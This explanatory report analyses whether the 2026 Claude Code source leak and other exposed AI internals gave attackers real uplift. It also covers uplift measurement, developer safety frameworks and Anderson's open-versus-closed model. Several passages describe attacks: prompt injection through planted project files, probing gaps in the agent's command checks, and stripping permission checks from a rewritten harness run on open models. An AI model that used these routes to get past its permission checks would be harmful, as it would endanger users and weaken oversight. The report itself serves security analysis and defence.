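# Do a frontier AI model's exposed internals help attackers build cyber-exploit tools?

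## What are a model's internals, and what would count as uplift?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to theirs but keep much about them private, including the models themselves, the software around them and the abilities of unreleased models. All of this makes up a model's internals. Some of it occasionally leaks, as happened with the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

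Frontier AI models are good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, so any exposure of their internals raises the worry that attackers will use what they learn to build better tools. As it stands, that worry is hard to assess, partly because "internals" covers things that have little in common, some of them nearly useless to an attacker without the others. It is also hard to assess because attackers already have access to plenty of AI without any leak.

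### What developers keep private

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of weights and an architecture. The weights are billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. The architecture is the network's design, including its size, how many layers it has and how they connect. Anyone who has both, plus enough hardware, can run the model. Someone with only the architecture would still have to train the model, which is the expensive part of building it.

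Developers' safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, filtering and banning accounts. These safeguards are a large part of why weights matter. Google warns in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, that releasing the weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it.

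A model by itself only takes in text or images and produces output. A harness is the software that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory, instructions and permission to act on a computer. A harness can easily be used with a different model. For example, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran Anthropic's Claude Code harness with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to study penetration testing, which means breaking into a network with its owner's permission to find weak spots. A leaked harness doesn't include a model, but whoever obtains it can supply one.

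The harness or the developer's servers hold the hidden instructions, text that the model reads before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. They also hold feature switches, which turn unfinished features on or off. A developer can change the instructions and switches after a leak, but nobody can recall leaked weights. The last item on the list is knowledge of what an unreleased model can do or where its developer hosts it. An attacker can't run this knowledge or copy it into a program, and can at most use it to decide what to target.

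Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone may download, run and modify these open-weight models. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or a licensed partner's. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could run and modify it much as they could an open-weight model.

An attacker could use exposed material to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on chosen data or tasks, such as examples of attacks. They could also copy the software into a tool of their own. Or they could attack the product and its users, by reading the code for flaws or learning which checks they would have to get past.

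| Exposed component | Fine-tune a model | Reuse in the attacker's own tool | Attack the product and its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes, as the model inside the tool | Yes, by rehearsing attacks on a private copy |
| Architecture | Only with the weights | No | Little |
| Harness code | No | Yes | Yes, by revealing flaws |
| Hidden instructions and feature switches | No | Yes, as text and ideas to copy | Yes, by revealing rules and checks |
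| Knowledge of unreleased capabilities or hosting | No | No | Only as a guide to targets |

The first column is almost empty. An attacker without the weights cannot fine-tune the exposed model on their own machines, and an attacker who doesn't need that particular model can download another one to fine-tune for free.

### Attackers and what they build

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised control or access. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched. An exploit tool is a program that packages exploits for repeated use, or that automates finding flaws and writing exploits for them.

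That work used to be slow, and few people could do it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a 2017 estimate that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took roughly three weeks. They argue that a shortage of trained attackers, not of weak targets, has kept the number of attacks down. Besides having an exploit, an intruder has to choose a target, get in, move between machines and steal something valuable, and until recently most of those steps needed a skilled human too.

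Attackers differ greatly in skill and resources. A novice works alone and relies on tools that other people wrote. Criminal groups have specialists and some money, and need to make a profit. A state has staff, patience and its own research. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a finer, five-tier scale from the research institute RAND, which runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions. The second tier, for example, is a single proficient person with a few weeks, personal equipment and up to $10,000.

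The tier matters because the same exposure helps some attackers more than others. A novice with a laptop cannot run the weights of a frontier model, which need racks of specialised hardware. A state could run them, but it may already have good models and good hackers. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers' policies concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally do not cover how the most skilled ones would use AI, though those could do the most harm.

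### Uplift and the choice of baseline

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with a given resource than with the best alternative already available. As a formula:

*Uplift = expected result with the exposure − expected result with everything else the attacker could already use.*

"Expected" means the average over many attempts, because any single attack may fail by chance. The second term is the baseline, and most disagreements about uplift are about what to include in it.

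Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an attacker goes after 100 targets. The attacker breaks into 2 without any AI, 11 with a free open-weight model, and 12 with the same model plus the leaked material. The campaign costs $13,200 in each case.

| What the attacker has (invented numbers) | Successes in 100 targets | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | $6,600 |
| A free model | 11 | $1,200 |
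| A free model and the leaked material | 12 | $1,100 |

The uplift is 10 percentage points against the no-AI baseline and 1 point against the free-model baseline. Both figures are correct, but 9 of the 10 points come from the free model rather than the leak. The free-model baseline is the right one for a question about leaks, because an attacker who gets leaked material can still use the free model.

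The two reckonings also differ on cost per success, with the leak saving $5,500 per break-in by the first and $100 by the second. Cost is often the better measure for criminals. In the simple economic model that Murphy and Stone start from, an attack goes ahead only if the expected return exceeds the cost, so a fall in cost makes new victims profitable. In the invented case, the free model makes it profitable to attack anyone worth between $1,200 and $6,600 to the attacker, and the leak adds those worth between $1,100 and $1,200.

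Uplift can also be measured as time saved, which is the expected time to a working exploit under the baseline minus the expected time with the exposure. Suppose an attacker needs 20 days without AI, 6 with the free model, and 5 with both the free model and the leak (these numbers are also invented). The leak then saves 15 days if the baseline is no AI, but only 1 if the baseline is the free model. An attacker who would have succeeded within a year anyway gains nothing in one-year success rate, but still finishes sooner. Even one day might matter if the software's maker is about to publish a patch.

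The baseline has to include every realistic substitute: free models, ordinary paid accounts, accounts opened with stolen credentials, and copies made by distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs without access to its weights. The baseline also changes as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. Weights stolen today may be very valuable until the lag ends and worth rather little afterwards, so a figure for uplift needs to state the date it applies to.

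Researchers and companies do not agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the conflicting usages. For RAND, uplift covers any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) reserves the word for help to people who intend harm. OpenAI has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the notion as "not well defined". That study also recorded volunteers who were misled by details the AI had made up about the laboratory equipment. Errors like these can make the difference in the formula negative.

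### How researchers measure uplift

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, which gives one group of people the resource, withholds it from a comparable group, and compares the results. Yu and colleagues did this with 40 penetration testers. They matched the testers in pairs by experience, chose at random which member of each pair could use AI, and gave everyone eight hours in identical copies of a network. Testers with AI made 15.3 valid findings on average, compared with 5.6 for those without it. In the AI group, 65% got findings on internal machines that outsiders cannot reach directly, compared with 15% of the others.

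That is a large effect, and the pairing makes it fairly convincing. But the comparison group had no AI, so the result corresponds only to the step from 2 to 11 in the invented example. To measure the step from 11 to 12, a trial of leaked material would have to give *both* groups a free model.

A human trial would also have to be very large to detect a small uplift. By a standard calculation, telling a 12% success rate from a 2% one takes about 100 independent attempts per group, assuming a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference. Telling 12% from 11% takes about 16,000, or about 27,000 at the stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new causal claims. Nobody will recruit that many hackers, so a leak could provide a small uplift that no human trial of ordinary size would find. A trial that finds no difference therefore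 doesn't show that the uplift is zero.

It is also hard to keep control groups from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can consult a chatbot after hours. Such use shifts the baseline unnoticed and usually makes the uplift look smaller than it is. The result also depends on what is counted. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the AI working alone made 22 findings, more than the average tester who had its help, but it never gained a foothold on any internal machine. The human would therefore seem a hindrance if the measure were findings, but indispensable if it were internal break-ins.

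Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a model attempts without human help, are much cheaper to run. In security, they are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Benchmarks allow thousands of attempts and clean comparisons between models, so they are the natural way to look for small differences. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the model is given an exact target, which a real intruder often lacks, and that its training data may include the published solutions. It also notes that models score so high on older benchmarks that further progress no longer shows.

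Scores also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Developers each use their own tools and prompts for this, so their results are hard to compare. The right number of attempts to allow depends on how much time and money the attacker is assumed to have. Zhang asks whether success within 5 attempts or within 100 is the better measure.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which researchers test attacks from start to finish. Unlike isolated exercises, it includes the long process of moving through a network one machine at a time. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that the simulated networks may have no defenders. A model whose activity is easy to detect could do well on such a range, yet be caught within minutes by a competent security team at a real company.

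Incident reports describe what real attackers did to real victims, which no test can replace. But they come late and cover only attacks that somebody noticed and chose to write about. They also lack a comparison, so a report that an intruder used a leaked tool doesn't show whether the same intruder would have succeeded with a free one.

### "Material uplift" in the developers' own rules

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commits the company to precautions once a model crosses one. For cyberattacks, the threshold is often a degree of uplift. Amazon's February 2025 framework sets it at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", enough for a moderately skilled attacker to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Amazon does not specify how much uplift is material.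 Microsoft uses the term "meaningful uplift" and Google uses "sufficient uplift". The Frontier Model Forum, whose members wrote these policies, acknowledges that such terms are ambiguous and that developers have to use judgement.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an outside review by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds, and the review's example of the problem was "meaningful uplift" with no definition of "meaningful". Companies can be more specific. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves AI is a full model generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The cyberattack threshold in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is partly quantified. It covers the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws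 that would take expert human teams a month or more to find, at an unquantified "significantly less cost and/or time" than would be feasible without frontier AI.

The missing baseline may be a worse problem than the missing number. Meta compares against a world without general-purpose AI. Google sets its threshold against a baseline without generative AI, but it also considers what other publicly available models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Amazon subtracts what people can do with publicly available tools, such as internet search. Its policy does not mention free open-weight models, but they are surely publicly available tools too. For the invented attacker, the uplift is 10 points under Meta's rule and probably 1 under Amazon's. Under Google's, it is 10 when setting the threshold and 1 when judging the remaining risk.

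Under California's SB 53, a developer can now face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. When the threshold is just the word "material", a violation seems hard to prove.

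## What did the Claude Code leak expose, and what did attackers do with it?

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. The leak is the closest thing there is to a natural experiment on exposed internals, because it allows a before-and-after comparison. Outside researchers had been finding flaws in the product since at least July 2025, which gives some idea of what people could do without the code. Everyone then got the code on the same day, and attackers have now had eight months to use it.

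### How the code got out

Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer, where it can read and edit files and run commands. Anthropic published it on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Companies usually compress a program before publishing it there, which removes comments and spacing and replaces meaningful names with very short ones. The compressed program runs just as well but is hard to read. A source map file matches the compressed code to the original so that engineers can trace an error to the line that caused it. Companies normally keep these files private.

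Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a 59.8 MB source map inside. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) explains that Bun, which Claude Code runs on, generates source maps by default, and nobody had set the package to leave them out. The map pointed to a publicly downloadable archive of the complete source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed this and posted about it on X.

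This kind of mistake is common. Apple and the identity-checking company Persona had both made it within the previous year, according to an analysis by the research firm Gartner that VentureBeat reports. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic similarly exposed an early version of Claude Code in February 2025, and InfoQ says the 2026 leak was reportedly the third. Some people may therefore have had readable source code for an older version of Claude Code for more than a year.

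### What the code contained

The archive held the entire harness, about 512,000 lines of code in 1,906 files. The permission checks were probably the most interesting part for an attacker. VentureBeat counts about 2,500 lines that vet the model's commands before they run, putting each one through 23 checks in sequence. Claude Code also has more than 40 tools, for jobs such as reading files and fetching web pages, each with its own definition and permission checks. Another component, 46,000 lines long, manages the context, which is the text the model receives as input, and condenses it when it gets too long.

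The leaked files also contained 44 switches for features that Anthropic had not released. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one, Kairos, as an agent that would run permanently in the background. Another was a cartoon companion that comments on the user's work. The files mentioned unannounced models too. According to the files, version 8 of one model, code-named Capybara, made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, up from 16.7% for an earlier version.

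Some of the leaked code was meant to protect Anthropic's secrets. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* (2026) describes a mechanism that inserts fake tool definitions into Claude Code's traffic to corrupt the training data of any competitor who records it. An "undercover mode" stops Claude from mentioning internal code names when Anthropic's staff use it on public projects.

The archive contained no model weights or customer data. The security company Zscaler (2026) adds that the leak did not include Anthropic's "safety pipelines".

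### Copies, takedowns and rewrites

Copies appeared on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, within hours. By 1 April, when Zscaler wrote about the leak, users had copied some of the repositories more than 82,000 times. Anthropic withdrew the package and sent GitHub a copyright notice, and GitHub temporarily removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations, which was more than Anthropic had wanted. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the notice named one repository, which belonged to a network of copies connected to Anthropic's own public Claude Code page. Anthropic then retracted the notice for everything except that repository, and GitHub restored the rest.

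Meanwhile, Sigrid Jin, a student at the University of British Columbia, and Yeachan Heo rewrote Claude Code in a few hours using ten AI agents. A rewrite in the Rust programming language collected 110,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, within a day. A takedown notice against copies of the original code doesn't clearly cover a rewrite. Gartner saw another legal weakness, because AI wrote about 90% of Claude Code and US copyright law requires a human author. IANS's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026) concluded within a week that the takedowns had failed and that the design was "effectively public".

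### What people expected to happen

Security companies mostly reacted with alarm. VentureBeat argued that readable code would spare attackers the work of research, and cited an analysis by Jun Zhou of Straiker, a company that protects AI agents. Zhou thought three kinds of attack had become practical because anyone could now see how the harness works. An attacker could plant instructions in a software project that Claude Code would mistake for the user's, look for gaps between the command checks, or combine the two.

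Trend Micro made a similar argument about hidden instructions. It reasoned that someone who knows the exact wording and order of Claude Code's safety rules can write text that is better at getting around them. Roy Paz of LayerX Security told Nolan that sophisticated attackers might learn how Anthropic deploys its models and use that to work around safeguards. Vishal Agarwal of the security company Averlon expected attackers to study how such agents interpret context and make decisions (Underhill, 2026, *Claude Code Leak Exposes AI Supply Chain Threats*).

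Zscaler went further and warned that existing flaws in Claude Code were now "far easier to weaponize". Anthropic had fixed both of the flaws Zscaler named by 28 December 2025, three months before the leak, so the warning could only apply to people who had not updated the program since then. Zscaler also expected attackers to find new flaws, which was a more reasonable worry.

These companies all sell protection against attacks, so they benefit commercially from alarm. They may still be right, but none of them estimated how much time or money an attacker would save. Melissa Bischoping of Tanium, another security company, was more measured in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026), calling the code "not a foolproof roadmap to exploitation", though a useful guide to how the tool handles inputs and resists abuse. Bischoping also expected criminals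 to build lookalikes of Claude Code that install malware.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (*Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). Anthropic was describing how the code got out, and it is true that nobody broke in. This doesn't really contradict the security companies, which were predicting what readers would do with the code afterwards.

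### How much was already public

Anyone could already download Claude Code in compressed form, which is the more serious problem for the predictions. Nikita Savchenko examined that file during the week of the leak and reports in *Claude Code's Source Didn't Leak. It Was Already Public for Years* that it was 13 MB long and had only 16,824 lines, or more than 700 characters per line. Anthropic had compressed the code but done nothing else to disguise it. A simple program took 1.47 seconds to extract about 148,000 pieces of plain text, including the hidden instructions and the tool descriptions.

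AI also makes compressed code much easier to read. Savchenko gave the file to Claude, which explained it. Another developer, Geoffrey Huntley, had used language models to turn an earlier version into readable code and published the result months before the leak.

Some of the supposed revelations were therefore not very new. Michael Bell of Suzu Labs told Underhill that the most important finding for government users was that Claude Code collects device and account details on startup, before the user types anything. Savchenko found that the ordinary compressed file contained the names of 837 of the events Claude Code records. Researchers who watched the program's traffic in 2025 had also seen it contact Anthropic's servers before they gave it any input.

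Savchenko sells software that disguises JavaScript code, and so has a commercial interest in saying that compression doesn't protect it. But anyone can repeat these measurements on the public file, and InfoQ makes the same basic point. InfoQ also says that the original names, comments and file structure made the leak "a qualitatively different level of exposure", which seems right. For example, VentureBeat reports that some of the comments warned that a certain pattern in the command checks had been exploitable in the past, so an attacker who read them would know where to start looking.

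The leak helps someone hunting for flaws by letting them read the original code instead of the compressed version with an AI model's help. Nobody seems to have measured how much time this saves, though the experiment would be easy. The leak surely helps, but much more by reducing reading effort than by revealing secrets.

### Malware in fake downloads

The first criminals to profit from the leak used it as bait to spread malware and didn't use the code itself. Within 24 hours, they had set up GitHub pages that offered "leaked Claude Code" with business features unlocked and no message limits. Zscaler found one of these pages near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code". The download installed Vidar, which steals passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets the attackers route their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

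The campaign's measured reach was small. Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* (2026) counted 533 downloads of the latest malicious file by the evening of 7 April. The page also had 838 stars and 1,060 forks, which are copies under other users' accounts. The true number of downloads is higher, because the attackers had replaced the file twice and the counts for the earlier versions are gone. But a download doesn't necessarily lead to an infection, and some downloaders were presumably security researchers collecting samples. Trend Micro also scanned 104 repositories that matched related keywords and were created in the week after the leak, and confirmed that two distributed malware.

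The attackers needed only the news of the leak; as Trend Micro puts it, they "did not need the source code itself". Their campaign had been running since February, probably under the same group, and used the names of more than 25 products. Every fake delivered the same malware. One earlier fake used the name of an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) notes that another security company, Push Security, had already warned about malware on fake installation pages for Claude Code.

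Without the leak, the group would presumably have carried on under some other popular name. The leak therefore added only the extra downloads that its publicity brought in, and nobody can work out how many there were without download counts for the other fakes. This harm is very little evidence about whether exposed internals help attackers, because a rumour of a leak would have worked almost as well.

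A separate attack on the same day is sometimes confused with this one. Early on 31 March, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a package that Claude Code relies on. People who installed or updated Claude Code through npm while those versions were available may have downloaded them. That attack began before Shou's post and was unrelated to the leak.

### A flaw in the blocking rules

Adversa AI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found a flaw in Claude Code by reading the leaked code. Under some conditions, Claude Code failed to enforce a user's rules against running particular commands. Adversa AI published *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) around 2 April, and two days later added a note that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the problem in version 2.1.90. The company called the flaw critical in the title but rated its severity one step lower, as high,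 in its own table.

Researchers took only a couple of days to find this flaw, which is the best evidence that readable code speeds up the search for flaws. Trend Micro treated the discovery as a sign that the worry about attackers reading the code was coming true. But the researchers published their work, and they might well have found a similar flaw without the leak, as plenty of others had.

Five weeks before the leak, two researchers at the security company Check Point publicly reported three serious flaws in Claude Code. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes how they read Anthropic's public documentation, tried out the settings and inspected the traffic between the program and Anthropic's servers. Two of the flaws let a malicious software project run commands on the computer of a developer who opened it. The third sent the attacker the developer's key to Anthropic's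 service, which could also give access to files that a whole team had stored there. Anthropic had patched all three flaws before they published anything.

There were also two closer matches. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws, records that Claude Code failed to enforce a user's rule against opening a certain file, and credits an outside researcher. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) records a very similar failure four months later.

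| Flaw in Claude Code | Source | Date | Time to fix | Relative to the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A project could run an attacker's commands once the user trusted it | Donenfeld and Vanunu | Reported 21 July 2025 | 36 days | Before |
| A project could run an attacker's commands without the user's consent | Donenfeld and Vanunu | Reported 3 September 2025 | 19 days | Before |
| Rules against opening certain files failed | GitLab | Published 3 October 2025 | Fixed by publication | Before |
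| A project could steal the user's access key | Donenfeld and Vanunu | Reported 28 October 2025 | 61 days | Before |
| Rules against opening certain files failed again | GitLab | Published 6 February 2026 | Fixed by publication | Before |
| Rules against running certain commands failed | Adversa AI | Published about 2 April 2026 | About 2 days | After |

The flaws found before the leak were at least as bad as the one found after it. Those Check Point found could give an attacker control of a developer's machine or the developer's access key, and two of them worked before the user had agreed to trust the project. So the leak doesn't seem to have made it possible to find a new class of flaw. It may have made flaws faster to find, but this is hard to tell because the leak also led thousands of people to study Claude Code. Some of them would have found flaws in the compressed version if they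 had spent the same week on it.

The quick fix also offers only limited reassurance. Anthropic had good reason to hurry because Adversa AI had made the flaw public. An attacker who found another flaw in the same code would keep it secret, and Anthropic wouldn't know there was anything to fix.

Researchers have kept finding flaws since the leak. *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, covers two that Novee Security presented at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. They let outsiders with no access to a project start Claude Code running on it, and Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed. It isn't clear whether the leaked code played any part. Adversa AI has since described a weakness that four coding agents share, and an attack that works on all four can't depend much on one product's leaked code.

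### Reuse of the harness

Developers made more visible use of the code than attackers did. Some rewrote it, and Nolan expected competitors to learn from the harness and improve their own products. *Inside Claude Code* more or less recommended this, telling readers they could revise their own systems to match.

An attacker could also connect one of the rewrites to an open-weight model and remove the permission checks, which would give them a capable agent without Anthropic's monitoring or account bans. But they could get such an agent without the leak. An ordinary setting in Claude Code controls which server it sends requests to, and other agent programs are free, including OpenClaw, which Jin and Heo used for their rewrite. The leaked harness adds little unless it is much better than the free ones at building exploits.

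### Attacks built from the leaked code

A news search up to December 2026 found no confirmed attack that used the leaked code and no exploit tool built from it. In late April, an OECD monitor classed the leak as a hazard rather than an incident because there was no sign of actual harm. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026) is weak evidence, though, because its explanation appears to be machine-written and relies on press articles.

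Attackers did target Claude Code users later in the year, but they did not get in through the leaked code. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) reported on 30 October that Cursor, a maker of coding software, had removed a malicious version of the Claude Code extension. Cursor traced the attack to a key exposed by one of its suppliers, Fireworks AI. According to Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026), up to 5,000 users may have received tampered versions. That upper figure is about nine times the 533 people known to have downloaded the fake "leak" by early April, although neither number is a count of actual victims.

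The lack of confirmed attacks is decent evidence against a large, obvious wave of attacks, because many security companies were watching for one and would have been eager to announce it. It is much weaker evidence against quiet use. Suppose an attacker studied the command checks in the leaked code and then wrote a malicious project to get past them. The victim would find the project but couldn't tell from it whether the attacker had used the leaked code or worked from the public documentation, as Check Point's researchers did.

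The code also goes out of date. Anthropic released more than a dozen versions of Claude Code in March 2026 alone. The general design probably changes slowly, but a flaw in version 2.1.88 is useful only until Anthropic rewrites that part of the program and the attacker's targets install the update.

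## Does keeping source code secret stop attackers?

Claude Code was a weak test of whether secrecy stops attackers, because anyone could already read its compressed file with some effort. Most commercial software is much harder to read, because companies ship it as a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs, and keep the source code private.

Keeping source code secret doesn't stop attackers. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46.5% of the vulnerabilities in the US government's catalogue of those attackers have actually used come from vendors that don't release source code. The catalogue has 1,635 entries according to Vals AI, so that is about 760 vulnerabilities. The percentage doesn't account for how much of the software in use is closed, so it doesn't show that closed software is as easy to attack as open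 software. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how much it slows attackers down.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is short and quick to replace if lost, but replacing the design of a cipher that a whole army uses takes far longer. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

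The principle is advice to designers not to rely on secrecy. It doesn't imply that secrecy is useless or that publishing a design does no harm, though people sometimes take it that way. A good login check would still work if its design were published, but its owner may keep the design private anyway to waste an attacker's time.

The principle also concerns designs, whereas many break-ins exploit mistakes in the code. A vendor can't fix an undiscovered flaw the way it would replace a lost key, because it doesn't know the flaw exists. Hiding the code makes the flaw harder to find for both attackers and friendly testers.

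### Anderson's symmetry argument

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that publishing source code helps both defenders and attackers find flaws, and that under certain assumptions the two effects are exactly the same size. Supporters of open-source software had long argued that many readers would find and fix its flaws, while vendors of closed software had replied that attackers can read the code too.

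The argument starts from a model of how testing makes software more reliable. Suppose random testing triggers a bug at a rate of *r* times per hour. The chance that the bug is still undiscovered after *t* hours is e^(−rt). Testers therefore find the easy bugs first. After *t* hours, most bugs with rates well above 1/t are gone and those with rates well below 1/t rarely cause failures, so the next failure will probably come from a bug with a rate near 1/t.

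To get the failure rate of the whole system, E, one adds up the rates of all the bugs that remain. Anderson's solution has the bugs spread evenly over orders of magnitude, with as many going off about once in 100 hours as about once in 1,000. The number of bugs near rate *r* is then proportional to 1/r, and the sum is simple:

*E = ∫ r × (K/r) × e^(−rt) dr = K/t*

After a system has been tested for time t, the average wait for the next failure is t/K, where K is a constant that depends on the initial quality of the code. The wait therefore grows only in proportion to the testing. Anderson's proof is brief and rather rough, but it fits what engineers had known for years, that a large system meant to run for 100,000 hours between failures needs at least that many hours of testing.

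Security flaws are one kind of bug, and an attacker is in effect a tester who doesn't report what they find. Suppose that working without the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. A later version of the paper, Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature systems. If the testers had the code but the attacker doesn't, the attacker finds flaws at a rate of K/(λt), so secrecy has slowed the attacker by a factor of λ.

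But Anderson points out that outsiders without the code do most of the testing of a big commercial product. A vendor might have dozens of testers on its staff and tens of thousands of volunteers trying out the finished program. Like the attacker, the volunteers lack the code, so their *t* hours of testing remove only as many flaws as t/λ hours with the code would have. Somebody with the code would then find flaws at a rate of K ÷ (t/λ), or λK/t. The attacker, working without the code, is λ times slower, so the two effects cancel and the rate returns to K/t.

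The table gives the attacker's average time to find a flaw after 10,000 hours of testing, using the invented values λ = 4 and K = 1.

| Who did the 10,000 hours of testing | Attacker without the code | Attacker with the code |
|---|---|---|
| People with the code | 40,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| People without the code | 10,000 hours | 2,500 hours |

The attacker waits 10,000 hours whether the product is open source or is closed and was tested by outsiders who didn't have the code.

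### How a leak breaks the symmetry

A leak gives the attacker the code but doesn't change the testing already done. The vendor gains nothing, because it already had the code. In both rows of the table, the attacker's wait falls by a factor of four.

For the closed product that outsiders tested, the attacker's wait drops to 2,500 hours once the attacker has the code. This is worse than if the product had been open from the start, because testing without the code left flaws that are easier to find with it. The damage is temporary if friendly readers get the code too. In the invented case, they would need to spend 7,500 hours reading it, and the vendor would have to fix everything they found, before the attacker's wait returned to 10,000 hours.

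A public leak is therefore better for the vendor than a quiet theft, at least on this model, because outsiders can read the leaked code and report what they find, which they can't do if a thief keeps it private. Thousands of people read Claude Code's source within days, and some reported what they found.

The model also assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that vendors fix them immediately. Anderson lists many ways these assumptions fail. For instance, source code shows an attacker which parts of a program are new, and new code has the most bugs. Vendors often put off fixes, and customers put off installing them.

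When flaws are hard to find, the attacker has the advantage even if both sides have the code. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and should find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has only a 0.1% chance of finding that same flaw.

Secrecy can also work for a long time because nobody bothers to look. Banks protected cash machine PINs with special processors whose design was fairly obscure, and for some 20 years few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more soon followed, and Anderson thinks the technology has been largely ineffective since then.

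### Stolen product code

In February 2004, parts of the source code of Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 appeared on the internet. Within days, somebody who had read the code published an exploit for Internet Explorer 5. Microsoft said that it had already found the flaw and that the latest version of the browser didn't have it. Nobody seems to have traced a large malware outbreak to the leak.

The theft from F5 in 2025 looked more dangerous. F5 makes BIG-IP, a product that manages and protects network traffic for large organisations. According to The Hacker News (2025), F5 discovered on 9 August that a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" had stolen part of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. F5 waited until October to tell the public, at the request of the US Department of Justice. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks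 After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reported that a senior US official then warned of potentially "catastrophic" break-ins.

Two days after the announcement, *F5 Breach* (Dimitrov, 2025) reported that F5 had no evidence of anyone exploiting the stolen material. This is only mildly reassuring, because a state that steals code to spy would use it sparingly, and victims had little time to notice.

The notes on undisclosed flaws were probably more useful to the thieves than the code, because they could start writing exploits immediately instead of first searching the code for flaws. BeyondMachines reports that F5 issued fixes for 44 flaws, including the ones described in the notes. Those fixes don't stop the thieves from searching the stolen code for other flaws.

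### Leaked attack tools

Leaks of attack tools have done far more visible harm. Mirai was malware that took over cameras and home routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. Its author posted the source code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016. Three weeks later, an attack by Mirai-infected devices overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and people in much of the United States couldn't reach Twitter or Netflix for hours. Antonakakis and colleagues, who tracked Mirai for seven months, counted 33 clusters of control servers and a peak of 600,000 infected devices. The leak didn't cause all of this harm, since Mirai had already carried out very large attacks before it, but it let many more people run their own version.

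The source code of the ransomware program Babuk appeared on a Russian-language forum in September 2021. By May 2023, the security company SentinelOne had counted ten ransomware families that used that code to attack a popular type of server software.

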